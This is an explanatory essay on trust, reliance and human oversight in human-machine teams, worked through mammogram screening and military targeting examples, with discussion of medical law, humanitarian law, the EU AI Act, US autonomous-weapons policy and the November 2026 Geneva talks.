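# Trust in Human-Machine Teams in Medicine and War

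## What is a human-machine team, and what does it mean to trust a machine?

A human-machine team is a group of people and machines that depend on each other's work to reach a shared goal. Engineers and psychologists who study aviation, industrial control and robotics have written about such teams for decades. The idea is now important in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine and war, where a wrong decision can kill. Much of the debate is about trust, because people can pass on a faulty system's errors if they trust it too much, or lose a good system's help if they trust it too little.

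Breast-screening programmes X-ray large numbers of women without symptoms, few of whom have cancer. Suppose software in a screening clinic marks each X-ray (a mammogram) as clear or suspect. A radiologist then looks at the image herself and decides whether to call the woman back for tests. The woman may die if a tumour is missed, and a false alarm means some frightening weeks and perhaps a biopsy.

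An officer at a military headquarters might use software that searches drone video and other sensor data and proposes targets, such as a vehicle that is probably a rocket launcher, along with its location. He decides whether to order a strike. He may have only minutes, and there may be civilians beside the vehicle whom the software was not built to count. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, treats military cases as the hardest because time is short, lives are usually at stake, and soldiers often have little chance to ask anyone outside for help.

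Both programs are decision support systems, which recommend, rank or flag and leave the decision to a person. An autonomous system, once someone has started it, selects and carries out some actions without a person approving each one. The difference depends on how people use the software as much as on the software itself. If the clinic let its program file every clear image without a person reading it, the same code would be working autonomously for those images.

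The usual terms for these arrangements refer to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves the action. A human on the loop watches the machine act and can step in, as an air-defence crew might when its launcher engages incoming missiles automatically. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. These terms describe a person's authority to stop the machine, not how well that person judges, so an officer who approves sixty proposals an hour without opening the video is still in the loop.

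People can see what goes into an opaque system, or "black box", and what comes out, but not how it gets from one to the other. Opacity is separate from autonomy, since a thermostat is autonomous but perfectly transparent, and the two programs above are opaque but, as described, not autonomous. Current image-reading programs are mostly neural networks, which compute their output from a vast number of numerical settings adjusted during training. A radiologist cannot learn by inspecting those settings why a particular shadow counted as suspect. Wood thinks it likely that many existing systems can never become transparent, and that transparency will get harder as systems advance.

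### More than a person with a tool

In *Coactive Design*, a method for designing robots that work alongside people, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) use interdependence to distinguish teamwork from tool use. A hammer depends on a skilled user, but that doesn't make the hammer and the carpenter a team. They define capacity as the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources needed to do an activity competently alone, and anyone or anything that lacks part of it is dependent. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships through which the parties to a joint activity manage these dependencies. Hard dependencies must be met for the activity to happen, while soft ones are opportunities to do it better.

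Their example is a blind person with a guide dog. The dog makes up for the person's blindness, but the person now has to direct the dog, a need that exists only while the dog is there.

The radiologist could read every mammogram alone, so her dependence on the software is soft. The officer's may be hard because, as Wood notes, modern armies gather more data than people can work through without automating part of the job. The programs depend on people too. Software that only finds and identifies vehicles cannot judge whether a strike would kill too many civilians to be lawful. In the clinic, somebody has to notice that the new scanner produces images unlike those the developers trained the software on. Using the software creates this extra task, just as working with the dog creates the task of directing it.

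A scale running from "manual" to "fully autonomous" describes a team poorly. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argued that levels of autonomy are an insufficient model for designing human-machine teams, largely because they do not account for how the members depend on one another. Moving a task from the person to the machine changes what each needs from the other, and the scale does not show that change.

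Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two requirements that designers must build into a machine from the beginning so that people can manage these dependencies. The first is observability, which means that users can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. The officer, for example, should be able to see which sensors a proposal is based on and how old the video is. The second is directability, which means that users can redirect the machine smoothly when they see a need. If the officer excludes the streets around a hospital, the next list of targets should leave them out.

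*Coactive Design* adds predictability, meaning that the machine behaves regularly enough for people to plan their own actions around it. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of US military AI, gives the example of supply convoys in which soldiers drive the lead truck and unmanned trucks follow. The US Army has been interested in such convoys, and researchers at RAND, a policy institute, estimated that they would put 37 per cent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. But a soldier driving in such a convoy needs to know what the system will do when it meets an obstacle.

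A machine can meet all of these requirements without anyone seeing inside it. An opaque system can display its status, accept corrections and behave regularly under test. But opacity makes predictability harder to establish, and it leaves people without some of the cues that human colleagues give each other. Klein, Woods and colleagues point out in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that the agreement to work together is mostly tacit, and that partners rely on subtle signals to show whether they are still taking part. A tired colleague may sigh or ask for a second opinion, whereas a classifier that receives a badly blurred image may output "clear" unless its designers gave it a way to flag the blur.

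Konaev and colleagues judged in 2021 that the intelligent systems of the day were still largely tools rather than true teammates, though the US Department of Defense wanted machines that could anticipate the intentions of the people beside them. Whether a machine counts as a teammate depends on how we define a team. The mammogram software doesn't qualify if members must care about the goal, but it can if they only have to depend on each other to complete a task, even though only the people care about the goal.

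### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

According to *Trust Us*, a paper that proposes a simple model of trust in AI, researchers in the field most often cite two works for their definition of trust, and the definitions differ.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust between people at work as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The truster expects the other party to do something that matters to the truster, and accepts being vulnerable whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Several things that resemble trust fall outside this definition. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict his reaction, so they avoid bringing him any.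 A farmer who plants in the hope of rain takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it, because trust requires another party.

The farmer example makes the definition awkward to apply to machines. Mayer and colleagues restrict trust to parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition, and it is not obvious that mammogram software is more like a colleague than like the weather. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, avoid this problem by allowing the trusted agent to be either a person or a piece of automation. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They draw on studies in which people respond to computers socially, much as they respond to human collaborators. These studies are decent evidence that people form trusting attitudes towards machines, but psychology alone will not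 settle whether those attitudes make sense.

One definition treats trust as an attitude and the other as an intention, meaning a readiness to take the risk. *Trust Us* connects them by describing the intention as the result of a person weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. For most purposes, it is enough to define trust as an attitude of willingness to depend on another under uncertainty and risk.

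Reliance differs from trust in that it means acting on a machine's output, which an observer can see. Lee and See separate the two with a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit, which they often do not. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

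Trustworthiness is the set of properties of a system, and of the people and institutions behind it, that warrant trust in it. Mayer and colleagues list three for human beings: ability, benevolence (wanting to do the truster good) and integrity (keeping to principles the truster accepts). Their model concerns how the truster perceives these qualities, and that perception can be wrong. Ability applies fairly easily to software. It is less clear what benevolence and integrity could mean for a machine, and researchers have proposed other ways to divide trust into facets.

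The mammogram case shows how far trust, reliance and trustworthiness can come apart.

Suppose the radiologist has watched an impressive demonstration of the software and would gladly depend on it, but the clinic has not yet connected it to her workstation. She does not know that it performs badly on images from her scanner. She trusts software that does not deserve her trust, but she is not relying on it.

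Suppose instead that she knows about the scanner problem and doesn't trust the software's marks, but the clinic has cut her reading time so much that she can look properly only at the images marked suspect. She now relies on the software hundreds of times a day, even though she doesn't trust it and it isn't trustworthy.

Or suppose the developers have fixed the problem and the software finds tumours very well. She remembers one bad miss from the early days and ignores every mark it makes. The software is now trustworthy, but she neither trusts it nor relies on it.

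A log showing that she agreed with the software in 95 per cent of cases is not enough to tell whether she trusts it, because she might have reached the same verdicts alone. Her answers to a questionnaire about trust may also differ from what she does at four in the afternoon with eighty images left, so measuring reliance properly takes more care than either method.

### Too much trust and too little

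Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for the ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

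Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often occur because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. In an invented example, 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have cancer. The software flags 90 per cent of the women with cancer, but also 10 per cent of the healthy women. It therefore flags 54 women with cancer and 994 without, so only about one flag in nineteen is correct. After a month of this, a radiologist could easily stop taking the flags seriously, even though the software finds nine cancers in ten.

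Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. The clinic that cut the reading time is an example. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which is a reason not to blame every failure on the user.

Lee and See link these failures to trust. Trust that exceeds what the system can do (overtrust) may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of what it can do (undertrust, which they call distrust) may lead to disuse. Misuse can also occur without overtrust, as when the radiologist with too little time misuses the software while hardly trusting it. A trusting temperament is also different from overtrust. Lee and See report an experiment with automation of constant reliability in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures,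 against 18.7 per cent for the others. Lee and See cautiously suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against better evidence, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. Researchers call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. The officer makes an error of commission if he accepts "rocket launcher" although a patrol has just reported a farm truck at that spot. The radiologist makes an error of omission if she misses a tumour because the machine marked the image clear. Overtrust can cause either error, but so can a heavy workload or the wish to save effort.

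Appropriate trust matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. Lee and See divide this match into calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and the system's capability. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in performance barely changes a person's trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole.

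Good calibration on average is not enough. Suppose the software reads most images well and those of dense breast tissue poorly. A radiologist whose trust fits its average performance will trust it too much on the dense images and too little on the rest. The kind of mark matters as well. In the invented screening numbers a clear mark is wrong about once in 1,500 images, while a suspect mark is wrong eighteen times in nineteen, and no single level of trust fits both. (Even the clear marks owe most of their accuracy to the rarity of the disease, since 99.4 per cent of the women were healthy to begin with.)

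A machine's capability also changes with conditions. Konaev and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its software had recognised pedestrians with high accuracy in simulations, but it performed much worse when people behaved unexpectedly, for instance by crossing outside a crosswalk or walking beside a bicycle. The level of trust justified by the simulations was therefore too high for real roads.

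The phrase "what the system can do" doesn't specify what people want it to do. Wood imagines a highly lethal drone that a regular army unit fighting an equal enemy would find trustworthy but a humanitarian peacekeeping force would not. Mayer and colleagues had made much the same point about trust in people, arguing that anyone asked whether they trust someone should first ask, "trust them to do what?" For the radiologist and the officer, the answer depends on what their professions require of them.

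## What do medicine and war require of the people who use autonomous systems?

The radiologist owes every woman she screens competent care, an honest account of the options and treatment as good as other patients get. The officer has legal duties towards the civilians near his targets, who have no say in what he does. All these duties predate the software, and most depend on someone knowing certain facts when the decision is made. An opaque system can keep those facts from the person deciding, and an autonomous system can act without a person making the decision.

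### Competent care

A doctor must meet the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would do in the circumstances. Under the English *Bolam* case of 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, the courts also ask whether that opinion is logical. A doctor can be wrong without being negligent, for example if she misses a tumour that competent colleagues might well have missed too.

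A radiologist may see nothing wrong in a mammogram that software has marked as suspect. She could ask a colleague what he had seen, but she cannot ask opaque software. To decide competently, she therefore needs to know how often similar marks are correct for similar women on her scanner.

A developer's own figures may not show how well a system works where it is used. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a program that warns American hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer had reported that, given one patient who develops sepsis and one who does not, the program would score the first higher 76 to 83 per cent of the time. At the University of Michigan's hospital it did so 63 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and at the alert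 setting under study it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. A doctor there who relied on the developer's figures would have trusted the program far too much, through no fault of her own.

Alex London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that doctors need evidence of accuracy more than they need explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers still do not fully understand how lithium steadies mood, yet few people would call those prescriptions careless. This is a good answer to the view that doctors must understand how all their tools work. But a lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, while a program's accuracy can drop after a software update or a change of scanner. A radiologist who uses a program that does not explain its results therefore needs someone to keep measuring its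 accuracy where she works.

If the clinic lets the software file clear images unread, no radiologist applies any skill to them. The clinic can then show competence only in its decision to set things up that way and in how it checks a sample of the filed images later. (Who is liable for a tumour in one of them is a harder matter.)

### Consent

Consent counts only if the patient understands what she is agreeing to. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would.

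The doctor has to know the risks and the alternatives, and something about the patient. A doctor can know much of this without knowing how the system works. "The computer flagged it" is a poor reason to give a frightened woman for a biopsy. Using the invented screening figures, the radiologist could instead tell her that about one woman in nineteen with such a mark has cancer, and that a biopsy would settle whether she does. Doctors already say roughly this about blood tests whose chemistry they could not explain.

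Treatment recommendations are more troublesome because they can contain a value judgement. In *Computer Knows Best?*, Rosalind McDougall (2019) considers software that ranks cancer treatments by how long patients are likely to live. Some patients would give up a few months of life to avoid severe side effects, and for them the top-ranked treatment is the wrong one to consider first. A doctor who doesn't know what the ranking is based on can't tell her patient about this choice.

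Lawyers disagree about whether doctors must tell patients that they used AI. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Glenn Cohen (2020) concluded that American doctrine would mostly not require it, just as it does not require doctors to list the textbooks and colleagues they consulted. Since September 2025, however, Texas law has required practitioners to tell patients about AI used in diagnosis. The case for disclosure seems strongest when the system acts alone, because a patient will assume that a doctor looked at her X-ray.

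### Fairness between patients

Doctors must not give one group of patients worse care than another without a medical reason. Doctors who use software can meet this duty only if someone knows how well the software works for each group, not just on average.

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program predicted what each patient would cost, without using race as an input, and the hospitals treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

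The researchers could find this because they had the scores and medical records of a whole hospital population. A single doctor has little chance of noticing something like this. Suppose that the mammogram software finds 90 per cent of cancers in most women but only 75 per cent in one minority, who make up 1,000 of the 10,000 women screened each year. At the same rate of disease, about six women in the minority have cancer. The software misses 1.5 of them in an average year, compared with 0.6 if it found 90 per cent of their cancers too. The radiologist would need many years to tell this difference from bad luck, even if she could follow the software's reasoning on each image. Hospitals, developers and regulators have to look for such differences.

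### What regulators ask of medical AI

The European Union's AI Act has a rule on human oversight, Article 14, which covers "high-risk" systems, including many medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
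- stay aware of "automation bias";
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or a similar procedure.

The required oversight increases with the risk and the system's autonomy. Under another article, hospitals and other users must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

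These duties do not apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect that month, had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The Act excludes systems made or used only for military purposes, so it will not protect the people near the officer's targets.

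Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological error, automation bias. But it requires only that the radiologist be able to stay aware of this bias, and awareness may not protect her much when she has eighty images left to read. A clinic could train her and give her an override button but still leave her too little time to disagree with the system.

American law puts more weight on whether a doctor can check the software's advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software that passes four tests is not a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let the professional independently review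 the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its reading of the third test, saying it would not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software passes the other tests.

The mammogram program fails the first test, so it is a device however well its output is explained. Software that reads only text and laboratory values may escape regulation, but an opaque program will have difficulty meeting the fourth test. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA also warned that automation bias grows in urgent situations, because the user has no time to consider anything else. Using these tests to decide what to regulate is sensible, but it depends on doctors actually doing the review that the software makes possible.

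In 2018 the FDA allowed the sale of a device that works without that review. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. An assistant at a family doctor's practice photographs the patient's eyes with a specified camera, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. No clinician needs to interpret the photographs. In *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the device on patients at ten practices. It detected about 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the others.

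The permission covers only adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and the software does not look for glaucoma or tumours in the same photograph. The regulator settled beforehand much of what a doctor would otherwise have to judge for each patient, such as whether the tool suits the patient and the camera. The practice still has to follow those conditions and tell patients what the test leaves out.

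Utah went further in January 2026, when it announced a pilot in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor's approval. The software asks patients about their condition and sends difficult cases to a doctor. The pilot excludes controlled substances, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the software renews that class without review. A state office allowed the pilot by waiving state rules, without a clinical trial like the one behind the retinal device. Even for a drug the patient already takes, the right decision may depend on something the patient did not think to mention, such as a pregnancy.

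### The law of attack

The officer's duties come from international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. They are set out most clearly in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The United States and Israel never ratified it, but they accept its basic principles as customary law that binds every state.

The principle of distinction allows the officer to attack only combatants, military objectives, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. If he doubts whether a person is a civilian, he must treat the person as one. He therefore has to know what the object in the video is and what people are using it for, since a truck full of shells can look the same as a truck full of flour. He also must not attack soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a system trained on uniforms and rifles might not detect that a soldier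 is surrendering or incapacitated.

Software that performs well in tests can still be wrong about most of the targets it proposes if real targets are rare. In another invented example, a district contains 5 rocket launchers and 2,000 ordinary trucks. The software recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of the trucks for launchers. It proposes about 5 launchers and 20 trucks as targets, so four proposals in five are wrong, as with the rare cancers in the screening clinic. An officer who knows this will insist on a second source before he strikes. Without some other safeguard, an autonomous weapon with the same software will mostly attack trucks.

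The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to give warning where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. This last duty is hard to meet with an autonomous weapon. If a school bus stops beside the targeted launcher after an officer has activated the weapon, the danger to civilians will not become apparent to anyone unless the weapon can detect the bus and classify it as civilian.

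According to Anews, in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop humanitarian law, has warned that this uncertainty makes the rules protecting civilians hard to follow.

The duty to take precautions can also be a reason to use the machine. If software spots people on a roof whom tired analysts miss, an army that has the software but doesn't use it may not have taken every feasible precaution.

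### Why finding the launcher is not enough

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose the officer's software never makes a mistake about vehicles, and it reports a launcher beside a block of flats. He still has to judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive before he knows whether he may strike.

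He needs an estimate of the civilian harm, which depends on the weapon he uses, whether the launcher's rockets will explode too, and how many people are at home, which might be ten at noon and eighty at night. Software can help, and armed forces already estimate such damage from building types, blast models and population tables. The estimate will still be badly wrong if forty displaced people moved into the basement last week.

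The military advantage of an attack is even harder to see. Destroying a rocket launcher might save hundreds of soldiers on the morning they cross a river within its range, but achieve very little a day later, when the crossing is over and the launcher is out of rockets. Video of the launcher could look almost identical on both days, because the difference lies in the commander's plan and in what intelligence officers know about the enemy's supplies. Engineers could feed the plan into the software, but plans change by the hour and commanders do not write all of them down.

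Even with both estimates, the officer has to compare soldiers' lives or ground gained with civilians' lives, and the law provides no formula for doing so. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. Like the medical standard of care, this test compares the decision with what a competent person would have done with the same knowledge.

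A programmer could replace the comparison with a fixed limit, such as five expected civilian deaths per launcher. The software would then allow up to five expected deaths whether the launcher was about to fire on a city or was broken and on a tow truck. A more detailed table of limits would help, but somebody would have to fill it in for situations they had not seen.

This argument has two weak points. First, people are not obviously good at judging proportionality either, and two reasonable commanders may disagree about the same strike. Second, the argument is much weaker where little can change between activation and attack. A warship's crew that switches on an automatic gun against incoming missiles, far from any civilian traffic, can judge proportionality correctly beforehand. The crew could not be as sure if the same gun were guarding a harbour full of fishing boats. So the law does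 not rule out every autonomous weapon, but it gives commanders a strong reason to restrict where and for how long one operates, and what it may attack.

### Is it wrong for a machine to decide to kill?

Some critics would object even to a machine that applied all these rules perfectly. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, asked in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill. On the view that it is, a person who takes a life should at least recognise that it is a human life and be able to hold back. A machine can do neither, so it treats its victim as an object to process. Robert Sparrow argues in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that war permits a soldier to kill an enemy only within a relationship in which the soldier still acknowledges the enemy as a person.

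The usual reply is that machines may kill fewer people wrongly. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure, and that it feels no panic or wish for revenge. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten reported mistreating civilians. The figures are good evidence that human soldiers fall well short of the ideal in the dignity argument, but they don't show how robots would behave. Arkin was writing about machines that he hoped engineers could build.

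Even if Arkin is right about the errors, Heyns could keep his objection, because he was asking whether the practice is wrong in principle. Dieter Birnbacher (2016) addresses that objection more directly in *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?*, where he doubts that it matters to a victim's dignity whether a person or a machine caused the death. An artillery crew shelling a map reference does not recognise anybody's humanity either, and few people think that artillery inherently violates dignity. Defenders of the objection can answer that the crew chose the place and the moment, whereas an autonomous weapon selects among people.

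The argument from dignity is strongest against weapons that target people and hardly applies to a gun that shoots down missiles. A bystander would probably prefer a machine that is wrong in one case in a hundred to a soldier who is wrong in one case in ten. If anyone can show that such error rates are real, this is a strong reason not to let dignity alone settle the question.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

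The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current text, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic testing, and training and tactics for each system. A Department of Defense summary adds that people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care.

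The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. Senior officials must approve most weapons that select and attack targets themselves, once before development and again before they reach the troops. In 2018 the government told other states that the word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that a person can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon without controlling it by hand. That fits the warship's crew well. It is less clear how much judgement remains when a commander releases a weapon over a city for a week, and the phrase does not specify how much is enough.

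Britain's rules use the phrase "appropriate human oversight", according to a comparison of national standards on The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional debate. In September 2025, forty-two states called for "meaningful human control", which supporters of the phrase usually take to require more than human judgement when a system is activated.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to object to the haste. He said the existing procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a limited area, allow people to stop them and resist enemy manipulation. He feared that adversaries might trick hastily fielded weapons into hitting friendly troops or local civilians to make allied governments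 close their bases to US forces.

The update was still pending in July, when Tan (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition. The deadline was 3 September. Later that month, *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, Fakti.bg's Bulgarian summary of *Washington Post* reporting, still described the January 2023 version as the American rule.

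Other American documents have changed. In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That promise is stricter than anything in the directive, but a future official could withdraw it without changing a rule.

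Congress may write the directive's central phrase into law, which would make it harder to drop. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would also preserve "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress, but does not specify what the required judgement would involve.

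### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed an international rule on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2024, a group of government experts began preparing recommendations for the treaty's review conference, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

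That agreement required concessions. At the group's last session, in early September, American and Russian diplomats removed the requirement that autonomous weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", according to *Washington Post* reporting summarised by Fakti.bg. They also removed a clause on ethical considerations and a provision that a person check certain targets before a strike. Someone judging whether a weapon deserves trust would ask whether it is predictable and reliable.

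The conference ran from 16 November until after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as the major opponents. Ukraine, which is at war, backed a binding protocol or was at least open to one, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua in *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

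Supporters of a treaty argue that machines cannot make the assessments the law demands and that accountability will suffer. The Brazilian ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The United States and Russia have long answered that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. It does, but it states general duties. A treaty could turn those duties into limits that an inspector or a court could check, such as how long a weapon may operate unsupervised.

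The compromise gives the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", Anews reports, although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. It also reminded governments that 163 states voted in a UN committee in October to call for negotiations on an instrument.

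The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a treaty again in 2028. *ΟΗΕ* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, reports that some observers and former military officials therefore think states should prepare to negotiate elsewhere. Governments negotiated outside the convention on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2008. The resulting treaties changed which weapons many armies stockpile, but the United States, Russia and Israel joined neither.

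## Why might these duties call for teams built on trust?

A radiologist who can override her software still has to decide when to do so, as does an officer whose orders leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment". If they cannot check every output, they need some basis for deciding which to accept and which to doubt. Nathan Gabriel Wood, a philosopher at the Hamburg University of Technology, thinks that basis has to be trust. In his July 2026 article, he argues that where mistakes are quickly fatal, people can use opaque and autonomous systems responsibly only in close teams, whose human members know the machine well.

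Many writers on medical AI want trust for a simpler reason, which is that doctors and patients won't use systems they distrust. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, a review of 33 papers, found that 19 discussed trust, some of them as a condition for adopting AI effectively, and that they did not explicitly define it. This gives anyone promoting a system a reason to want people to trust it, whether or not it deserves trust. Wood's argument starts from what professionals owe to other people. He does not number his steps, but they come to roughly this:

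1. Duties such as proportionality and competent care require judgement about the particular case.
2. Nobody can fully predict how an opaque system that adapts to its surroundings will behave.
3. People often have too little time, or too many outputs, to check each one before acting on it.
4. Someone therefore has to decide when to depend on the system without checking.
5. People may die if that person depends on the system when it is wrong, or ignores it when it is right.
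6. So the people who work with such systems need appropriate trust in them, and teams that build it.

### How well the steps hold up

The claim about judgement fits the officer's strike well, but it fits less well when someone can make the judgement beforehand, as the FDA did for the retinal device.

Wood infers the unpredictability partly from his definition of AI, which he takes from the computer scientist Pei Wang: a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system is bound to surprise people sometimes. But a typical mammogram program stops learning before it reaches the clinic, and it always gives the same answer for the same image. The radiologist can't predict which cancers it will miss, but she may know quite accurately how many, as long as the women screened and the scanner stay much the same. In war, the enemy paints trucks and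 builds decoys to fool the software, so past error rates are a poorer guide.

Wood accepts that using a "fundamentally or egregiously unpredictable" weapon would be impermissible, because soldiers could not control its effects. His argument is therefore about systems that are predictable enough to use lawfully but still too unpredictable to leave unsupervised. It is hard to say how many real systems are in that range.

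Adding staff can sometimes make up for a lack of time. If a proper check of one target takes ten minutes, an officer who receives sixty proposals an hour can check only six of them, but ten officers could check them all. Many European screening programmes already pay for two radiologists to read every mammogram. But if a missile will arrive in ten seconds, extra officers still could not check an automatic gun's decisions.

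Too much trust and too little can both kill, but they are not equally bad. When the officer doubts whether a person is a civilian, the law requires him to hold his fire, so for strikes on people too much trust is usually worse. For the warship's crew, too little trust may be worse, since ignoring a real missile could kill everyone on board, while firing at nothing over an empty sea wastes ammunition. How readily someone should act on a machine's output depends on the harm each error could cause as well as on the machine's accuracy.

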